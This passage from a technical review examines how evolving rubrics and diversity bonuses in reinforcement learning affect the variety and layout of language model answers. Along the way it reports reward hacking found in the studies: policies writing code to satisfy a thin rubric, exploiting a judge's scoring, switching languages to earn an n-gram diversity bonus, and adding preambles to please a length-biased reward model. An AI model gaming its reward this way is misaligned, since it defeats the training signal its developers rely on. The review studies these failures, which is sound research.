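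Wang and colleagues also checked the reward against a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which compared pairs of answers without a rubric. At the end of training with a fixed rubric, the reward ordered 38.4% of pairs the same way as this judge. With HarnessRL, the figure was 48.9%, still less than half.

These comparisons all measure quality or reward accuracy, not how much the answers differ within a prompt or across prompts.

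It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from changing the rubric during training, because DR Tulu and OnlineRubrics also make it longer by adding criteria to a fixed list. Rezaei and colleagues argue theoretically that their method should improve training because the error in the policy's update has an upper limit proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. A fixed rubric that already contained those criteria would have the same advantage. The missing test is to train a new model on a fixed list of all the criteria from one run.

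### Shortcuts that new criteria can close

In a small experiment, Shao and colleagues show one unwanted form of answer becoming rarer. They trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before answering. The initial rubric's only criterion was that the response mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some answers contained Python code instead of a survey. One program loaded a file of survey responses and calculated how similar they were, as if the request had been for a questionnaire.

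The fixed rubric did nothing to discourage the code. With evolving criteria, GPT-4.1 wrote negative criteria against it, and answers containing code became less common. This was a real correction, but the initial rubric was so thin that almost any sensible addition would have improved it. The change probably also made the answers more alike, since the surveys remained while the programs became rarer, but that loss of variety was an improvement.

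The habits that make up a chatbot template are less obviously wrong than a stray program. OnlineRubrics produced some criteria that might curb these habits, including one that an answer should avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". HarnessRL looks for criteria that every answer meets through generic content, such as a disclaimer or a polite closing, so that it can tighten their wording. Both are direct attempts to stop a template from earning points, but neither study counts lists or stock closings before and after.

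### Alternating between two rubrics

Suppose training chooses rubric *k* with probability *q<sub>k</sub>*, whatever the answer, and nothing in the prompt reveals the choice. The policy then has to use one distribution of answers for all the rubrics, and its expected reward for answer *y* is the average

$$\bar r(x,y)=\sum_k q_k\,r_k(x,y)$$

Because the KL penalty doesn't depend on the rubric, alternating between rubrics has the same optimum as using a fixed rubric that gives their average reward at every step. In theory, alternation preserves a style only if some of the rubrics favor it enough to offset the others.

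The dice question shows how much opposition between rubrics is needed. At the start, 20% of answers have headings, and β is 0.05. Rubric A gives headed answers 1.0 and prose 0.875. Its mirror image reverses those scores, and a milder opponent gives headed answers 0.95 and prose 1.0. The last column of the table shows the direction of the GRPO update when answers differ only in style, ignoring the KL penalty.

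| Rubrics in use | Average lead of headed answers | Headed share at the optimum | Average push under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.125 | 75% | toward headings |
| A and its mirror image, half the steps each | 0 | 20% | none |
| A and the milder opponent, half the steps each | 0.0375 | 35% | none |
| A in 40% of steps, the milder opponent in 60% | 0.02 | 27% | toward prose |
| Several rubrics, each favoring headings by 0.125 | 0.125 | 75% | toward headings |

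The last row is the most relevant to ordinary rubrics. A developer could rotate among three rubrics, one requiring numbered sections, one bold labels and one a summary table with a title. If answers with headings lead by 0.125 under each of them, the optimal share is the same as under rubric A alone, because changing the rubric at every step doesn't change the advantage of headings.

The two right-hand columns differ in the third and fourth rows because GRPO's standardization removes the effect of the reward gap's size. Rubric A therefore pushes the model toward headings as strongly as the milder opposing rubric pushes it toward prose, even though the milder rubric's reward gap is less than half as large. If each rubric applies in half the steps, the two effects cancel. If the milder rubric applies in 60% of steps, the model moves toward prose, although the average reward is still higher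 for headings.

This is exact only when the answers are equally good in content. If content quality varies independently of layout, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the advantage of answers with headings is about 0.6 higher than that of answers without them under rubric A, and about 0.25 lower under the milder opposing rubric. Alternating the two rubrics evenly would then push the policy toward headings early in training, and the push would fade as the content became uniformly good.

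Rubrics whose effects cancel on average don't return the policy to its original mixture either. If chance raises the share of answers with headings from 20% to 60%, the two rubrics still cancel, and only a KL penalty pushes the share back. Rubric A alone leads to 75% headings and its mirror image alone to about 2%, so the share swings between those values if each rubric stays in force long enough for training to settle. Without a KL penalty, long training under A could nearly eliminate prose. Once prose makes up 0.1% of answers, only about 1.6% of groups of sixteen contain any, so the mirror rubric rarely has a prose answer to reward.

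### A habit that every answer shares

In the three methods above, the new criteria depend on the policy's answers, so the formula for a fixed average doesn't fully describe these methods. They could in principle do better than blind alternation by adding criteria that counter a habit as it spreads, but they have to do so before it appears in every answer.

Suppose DR Tulu's active list contains a criterion that rewards headings. The criterion's scores have the highest standard deviation when half of the eight answers have headings, so the filter is most likely to keep it while headings are becoming more common. Once all eight answers have them, the standard deviation is zero and the filter removes the criterion. Headings then no longer affect the reward, but they remain in the answers. The KL penalty for using them is small. If 20% of the starting model's answers had headings, using them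 in every answer would add a penalty of DR Tulu's KL coefficient, 0.001, times ln 5, or about 0.0016, on a reward scale where a perfect answer earns 1.

The system is also unlikely to write a criterion against the headings at that point, because it instructs GPT-4.1 to exclude any criterion that applies equally to all the answers. This is sensible, since such a criterion provides no training signal in GRPO, but it means the generator will probably ignore a template once every answer uses it.

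One version of OnlineRubrics is more likely to detect the shift to headings, because it compares the current policy with the starting model. If the starting model writes prose, the headings show up as a difference. But once all of the current policy's answers have headings, a criterion against headings doesn't change their advantages. To recover prose, training needs some prose answers in the group. Hints like HarnessRL's could help produce them, but HarnessRL uses hints to satisfy criteria that the policy can't yet meet, and nobody tested them as a way to bring back a lost style.

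### Prompts that reveal the style

If the prompt indicates which style is appropriate, the policy can vary its style by prompt. Suppose half the prompts ask for a structured guide and use rubric A, and the other half ask for a short conversational reply and use its mirror image. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy uses headings in 75% of the guides and 2% of the replies.

Layout then varies more across prompts but somewhat less among answers to the same prompt. An answer to a guide prompt and an answer to a reply prompt had the same layout 68% of the time at the start, but only 26% of the time at the optimum. Two answers to the same reply prompt match 96% of the time at the optimum, because nearly all are prose. Most users would be better off overall, since the layout suits the request.

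A rubric that stays fixed for each prompt is enough to produce such a policy, provided the prompt gives some clue to what its rubric rewards. The nursemaid's elbow question doesn't give one.

DR Tulu offers some indirect evidence that a model can keep separate styles. Its reinforcement learning used only questions that call for long reports, yet its average accuracy on three sets of short factual questions rose from 58.0 to 61.3. The evidence is indirect because these scores measure correctness, not length or layout. Shao and colleagues had deliberately included short questions in the earlier fine-tuning. They contrast DR Tulu with Ai2 ScholarQA, which follows a fixed procedure for writing reports. When asked to name two scientists in fewer than ten words, ScholarQA wrote two full sentences with citations.

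### The costs of changing the criteria

Rubric changes made during training can reverse earlier ones. In HarnessRL without the critic and memory, 22.3% of the rubric changes late in training reversed a recent change to the same criterion, compared with 1.6% when both were used. The checks take time, and each training step takes about 1.6 times as long as with a fixed rubric. HarnessRL still reached its best score on the outside benchmarks sooner because it needed about half as many steps. It took 17.5 hours on the researchers' cluster, compared with 20.4 hours for the fixed rubric.

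The training reward also becomes harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues followed one question, about the properties of cellulose filter paper, through a whole run. Between steps 130 and 260, the average reward fell from 100 to 32.8, while quality as measured by Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 58.1 to 61.0. The reward fell because the rubric had become stricter, so someone watching only the reward could have stopped a run that was going well.

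On the same question, HarnessRL removed a criterion too early. At step 130, when every answer had a perfect score, it deleted a criterion about naming a chemical reaction. At step 260, it restored two criteria on the chemistry involved, and at step 280 it reduced their weight.

DR Tulu had a similar problem with its separate reward for citations. Shao and colleagues switched this reward off after 650 steps because it had stopped improving and was slowing training. A comparison up to step 1,300 found no harm, with average scores of 61.2 without the reward and 60.6 with it. But citations later got worse, so the researchers switched the reward back on at step 3,350. Even after a reward stops improving, it may still be keeping the model from forgetting what it learned.

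Any method that removes a criterion once every answer meets it risks removing one that still matters. If all eight answers to a medical question tell the user to call an ambulance, DR Tulu's filter would delete an active criterion requiring that advice. The filter doesn't remove criteria on the permanent list, which is a good reason to keep safety requirements there, but a requirement for headings on that list would also stay.

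New criteria can also introduce the preferences of the model that writes them. Rezaei and colleagues found that recurring themes in the criteria OnlineRubrics added to human-written rubrics included structural organization, evidence, practicality and causal reasoning. The method can therefore add a criterion that discourages excessive lists for one prompt and one that indirectly encourages them for another.

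Specific factual criteria leave less room for such preferences. Shao and colleagues found that 52% of DR Tulu's evolving criteria stated exactly what an answer should contain, instead of asking it to discuss a topic or have a certain style. The share was 22% for criteria that a model wrote without searching. Any evolving criteria about style or structure are among the other 48%, but the researchers don't say how many there were.

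Using one model in several roles could make its preferences harder to detect. HarnessRL uses Gemma 4 31B to mark the answers, diagnose faulty criteria, propose new ones and approve the changes. In one DR Tulu experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote the criteria and judged the answers of a policy that had also started as Qwen3-8B. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 58.3, only 1.3 points lower than with the GPT models, so a weaker generator can still improve quality. But Qwen3-8B might treat its own usual layout as normal, and would then be unlikely to write a criterion against it.

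Changing the rubric doesn't remove the judge's own preferences, even if the new criteria are neutral, because each of these runs used one judge throughout. Shao and colleagues suspect that their model learned to raise its scores from GPT-4.1-mini in ways that other judges didn't reward, since the run with the highest training reward had much lower benchmark scores than another run. If a judge scores answers with headings higher under every rubric, they keep that advantage when the rubrics alternate. DR Tulu and HarnessRL both set β at 0.001, which is low enough for even a slight advantage to make headings nearly universal at the optimum.

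## Rewarding variety across a set of answers

A rubric scores one answer at a time, no matter how often it changes during training. If sixteen answers to a prompt each earn 0.9, the total is 14.4 whether the answers are all different or all copies of one another. GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero in both cases, because each reward equals the group average.

Giving equally good answers the same reward can reduce variety, because training often doesn't keep those answers in their original proportions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on problems with several correct solutions, such as coloring a network so that connected points have different colors. A program identified which solution each answer reached, and every correct one earned the same reward. Across three algorithms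 and five kinds of problem, variety among correct answers fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. On the Python problems, the model solved 73 of 128 test items in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards. The researchers attribute this to small early leads: a solution that is slightly more common at first appears in more samples, so training reinforces it more often.

### Adding a term for difference

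One remedy is to make each answer's reward depend on the other answers in its group. On the dice question, answers with headings and LaTeX score 1.0 and answers in prose score 0.875. An answer's difference is the share of the other fifteen answers that don't use its layout. The table shows the reward calculated in two ways, as the rubric score plus a quarter of the difference and as the rubric score times the difference.

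| Group of sixteen | Answer | Rubric score | Difference | Added at weight 0.25 | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 headed, 12 prose | Headed | 1.000 | 0.80 | 1.200 | 0.800 |
| | Prose | 0.875 | 0.27 | 0.942 | 0.233 |
| 12 headed, 4 prose | Headed | 1.000 | 0.27 | 1.067 | 0.267 |
| | Prose | 0.875 | 0.80 | 1.075 | 0.700 |

While headings are rare, the bonus favors them, as the rubric does. Once they are common, prose earns more despite its lower rubric score. If *h* is the headed share and *w* the weight of the bonus, the two layouts earn the same on average when

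$$1+w(1-h)=0.875+wh,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\tfrac12+\frac{0.0625}{w}$$

At a weight of 0.25, the balance is 75% headings, and at a weight of 1 it is 56%. At 0.125 or less, the bonus is too weak to stop headings from taking over. Multiplying gives a balance of about 53%. These figures ignore the KL penalty and chance variation in small groups, but they show that a bonus can keep a layout in use without any change to the criteria. The rubric score is lower as a result, averaging 0.97 at 75% headings instead of 1.0.

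This works only because the example defines difference by layout. A measure that compares meaning would treat the answers with headings and the answers in prose as the same, since the mathematics is identical. The bonus also compares only answers to the same prompt, so a model that used the same mixture of layouts for every question would receive the full bonus.

### Multiplying quality by difference

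DARLING, a method described in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), multiplies each answer's quality by its diversity to get its reward. A classifier trained on human judgments decides whether two answers say essentially the same thing, and an answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. In one of the paper's examples, two of four programming jokes rely on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two are unlike any of the rest. The "bug" jokes each have a diversity of 2/3, and the other two each have a diversity of 1. If all four have a quality of 0.9, each "bug" joke gets a reward of 0.6 and each of the others gets 0.9.

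The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 real chat prompts, generating eight answers to each and scoring their quality with a reward model. The last column of the table shows the number of meaningfully different answers on the NoveltyBench benchmark. "Undivided" means the researchers left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Training | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Different answers |
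|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| GRPO, undivided | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Meaning bonus, divided | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Meaning bonus, undivided (DARLING) | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

Ordinary GRPO removed about 60% of the different answers. GX-Chen and colleagues had found almost no loss in a similar test on a smaller model, so the damage evidently varies widely between setups. DARLING kept the variety and improved quality. The bonus achieved less than half of this gain when GRPO still divided by the standard deviation, which Li and colleagues say magnifies noise in the reward. Omitting this step might help with rubrics too.

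NoveltyBench is not a fully independent test of DARLING's training, because both use classifiers trained on the same human judgments. DARLING therefore rewards the model for something close to what NoveltyBench measures.

An example from the 70-billion-parameter model also shows that the bonus can vary the recommendations without varying the form of the answers. A user asks for one shop to buy a leather wallet from, without the reasoning behind the choice. The untrained model answers "Amazon" four times. The DARLING model suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, which is more useful variety. But all four of its answers go on to praise the shop's range, photos or leather at length, which the user didn't want.

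### Giving unusual stories more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, apply the idea to preference optimization. Their data come from a Reddit forum where many people write stories for the same prompt and readers vote on them. For each pair of stories, training favors the one with more votes, and the new method, DDPO, multiplies the usual loss for the pair by the winner's deviation *δ<sub>w</sub>*:

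$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPO}}=\delta_w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

A story's deviation starts as its average embedding distance from the other stories for the same prompt. The researchers then subtract the lowest value and rescale the results so that they average one. For example, four stories with average distances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 get weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the model learns nothing from the two most typical stories when they win. With at most four stories per prompt, quality fell. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced variety somewhat.

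The distance can be based on meaning, style or both. The style embeddings measure whether two texts read as if the same person wrote them. That is closer to what people mean by a template than similarity of content is. Weighting by style made the stories more varied in style.

Five of the researchers then compared sets of four stories without knowing which model wrote them. They judged the sets from the combined version of DDPO more varied than GPT-4o's in every comparison. Against ordinary DPO, they judged the DDPO sets more varied in 62% of comparisons and less varied in 26%. They found the best story in the DDPO set in 68% of comparisons with GPT-4o, and in GPT-4o's set in 24%. However, they read summaries instead of the stories, so they couldn't judge style or notice a weak ending.

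In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DDPO on their own selection of stories from the same forum. Only 1.7% of the resulting stories counted as complete, and human readers rated their quality 1.8 out of 5. This is a rival team's reproduction, and more tuning might have improved the results, but summaries could have hidden the same fault in the original test.

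### Six numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) takes its title from a test in which a model names a shade of blue 100 times. The untrained Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades, and the trained model gave 40. The method, MoDA, conditions the policy on a "mode", which is simply a numbered role. A line such as "You are role 3" goes into the model's instructions with no description of what role 3 is like. During training, the model answers each prompt once under each of six roles, and GRPO compares the six answers. The reward for answer *i* is

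$$r_i=\lambda_q q_i+\lambda_d\,g_i\,d_i+p_i,\qquad d_i=\min_{j\neq i}\frac{1-\cos(e_i,e_j)}{2}$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is a quality reward based on a reward model, and *p<sub>i</sub>* subtracts points for excessive length, switching language or mentioning the role. The bonus *d<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding distance to the nearest other answer, so two near-copies get almost no bonus even if the other four answers are far away. The gate *g<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the answer passes a quality bar and 0 otherwise.

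The bar differs by prompt. The researchers score five answers from the untrained model and set the threshold at

$$\tau=s_{\min}+\alpha\,(s_{\max}-\bar s)$$

If scores run from 1 to 4, the untrained model averages 3, and *α* is 0.5, the threshold is 1.5. An answer could score well below that average and still qualify for the bonus, although it would earn less for quality.

The researchers tested variety on four tasks: open-ended chat (Infinite-Chat), NoveltyBench, proposing hypotheses from a dataset (HypoBench), and inventing the title and abstract of a future paper from earlier ones (PreScience). The table compares Qwen3-8B before and after training, without written-out reasoning. Quality is scored on a separate scale for each task.

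| Task | Distance before | Distance after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-Chat | 0.132 | 0.482 | – | – |
| NoveltyBench | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| HypoBench | 0.144 | 0.547 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| PreScience | 0.155 | 0.176 | 4.25 | 3.96 |

Variety rose sharply on three tasks, while quality rose on one and slipped on two. DARLING, trained on the same base model with its original recipe, reached a distance of only 0.185 on Infinite-Chat, though a competitor again ran it. Average accuracy on seven general tests also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%, but two multiple-choice tests account for about five sixths of that gain. The model was given a role in the variety tests but not in the general tests, so these results don't show whether its answers to ordinary prompts, which have no role, became more varied.

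The results for the version that reasons before answering need more caution. The average distance between its answers on Infinite-Chat reached 0.909, while its quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, which used different embeddings, random answers to unrelated prompts were 0.895 apart. Answers to one question shouldn't be that far apart unless some are off topic.

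The role numbers alone don't explain the gains. Full training produced 77% more distance between answers than giving the untrained model the same role instructions. Training with roles but rewarding only quality produced less varied answers than the untrained model gave with those instructions.

In one printed example, the prompt asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The untrained model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times, in plain prose. The six roles named six different books, but four had "Night" or "Midnight" in the title, and four answers added a labeled section on why the book was popular. The choice of book became more varied, but a stock layout appeared, which a distance based on meaning does little to discourage.

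### Cheap differences and worse answers

A model can also earn a diversity bonus with useless changes. Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with a measure of the share of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. On competition mathematics, the model then often switched languages or commented on the problem's difficulty. Its accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, below ordinary GRPO's 23.4% and DARLING's 26.9%. Comparing meaning prevents such changes from earning the bonus, and penalties can deter others. *Diverse, not Short* describes a related precaution of keeping answer length equal when selecting training examples for variety.

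But a penalty prevents only the exploits that someone anticipated. When the MoDA team trained another model, GLM-4-9B, to give more varied answers, it began adding stock preambles such as "As a model…", apparently because the reward model scored longer answers higher. Removing the preambles raised its NoveltyBench quality score from 2.74 to 3.30.

A more serious objection is that an answer may be unusual because it is wrong. Suppose seven of eight answers to a factual question are correct, equivalent and score 0.9, while the eighth is wrong and scores 0.2. If the reward multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it, each correct answer gets 0.9 × 1/7, or about 0.13, and the wrong one gets 0.2. A pass-or-fail score prevents this because the wrong answer scores zero, which stays zero when multiplied. A rubric usually gives partial credit, so it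 needs a separate minimum quality score.

The MoDA experiments support using a quality threshold. When the researchers rewarded only difference, answers varied the most, but accuracy under the numbered roles collapsed. When they added the quality and difference rewards together without a threshold, a low weight on difference gave modest variety, and high weights gave poorer answers.

d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid the bonus altogether. They save one correct example of each solution the model finds and keep training on all of them equally often, which improved both accuracy and variety at three model sizes. Unlike forward KL, which protects whatever the starting model already wrote, this protects only answers known to be correct. With a rubric, someone would first have to decide what score counts as success and when two answers count as the same solution.

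### A three-item checklist with a bonus

The closest of these experiments to a rubric with a diversity bonus is DIVLM, the method that Solati Dehkordi and Lampos developed for short stories. It checks whether a story follows the prompt, avoids commentary about itself and reaches an ending. The average of the three results is the quality score *Q*, except that badly flawed text gets −1. In effect, this is a fixed rubric with three equally weighted criteria that are the same for every prompt. The bonus *D* averages scores for variety in genre, tone, style and names across ten stories, and the reward is

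$$R=\begin{cases}Q & \text{if } Q<2/3\\ Q+D & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A story that fails one check can still receive the bonus. An unfinished but unusual story with *D* = 0.9 would score 1.57, more than the 1.4 for a finished, typical one with *D* = 0.4. However, 98.5% of the trained model's stories were complete, so this loophole did little harm here.

Before this stage, the researchers trained the model further on published fiction. The table shows each step separately for Llama 3.1 8B. All values run from 0 to 1. "Target variety" is the average of the four scores that make up the bonus.

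| Training | Quality | Target variety | Style variety | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.125 |
| Fiction only | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.174 |
| Checklist and bonus only | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.167 |
| Fiction, then checklist with embedding bonus | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.230 |
| Fiction, then checklist and bonus (DIVLM) | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.226 |

In the fourth row, rewarding embedding distance increased that distance but made the stories less varied in style than those of the untrained model, so difference needs to be defined carefully. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* similarly reports that types of opening and emotional arcs still became uniform under training designed to preserve diversity.

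Naming the categories solves this problem but builds in other preferences. DIVLM rewards an even spread over humorous, somber and neutral tones, so the highest-scoring set of ten stories about a child's funeral would include at least three humorous ones. Its style categories are description, action and dialogue, and no category covers headings or layout.

The target scores favor DIVLM because it trained on them, but human readers also rated its stories as more varied. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave DIVLM 3.9 for variety, compared with 3.0 for DDPO and 2.8 for DQO. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) introduced DQO, which also trains for quality and variety in meaning. DIVLM and DQO both scored about 4.0 for quality.

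A diversity bonus can therefore work alongside a short, fixed checklist. But no run in the comparison used the checklist without the bonus, so it doesn't show whether the checklist alone would have made stories more alike. Three basic checks also put far less pressure on form than RubricHub's thirty or so criteria per medical prompt. DARLING and MoDA took their quality scores from reward models and DDPO from readers' votes, so their results don't show the effect of a fixed checklist either.

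A direct test would train one model twice on the same detailed rubrics, with and without a bonus for variety, and then compare whole sets of answers, as Hou and colleagues did for RISE-RL's stories. To stop the model from reusing one template across prompts, the bonus would also have to compare the layout of answers to different questions. This could reward unsuitable layouts. A condolence letter set out as a table would earn the bonus for differing from the rest of the batch, unless the rubric had a criterion against it.
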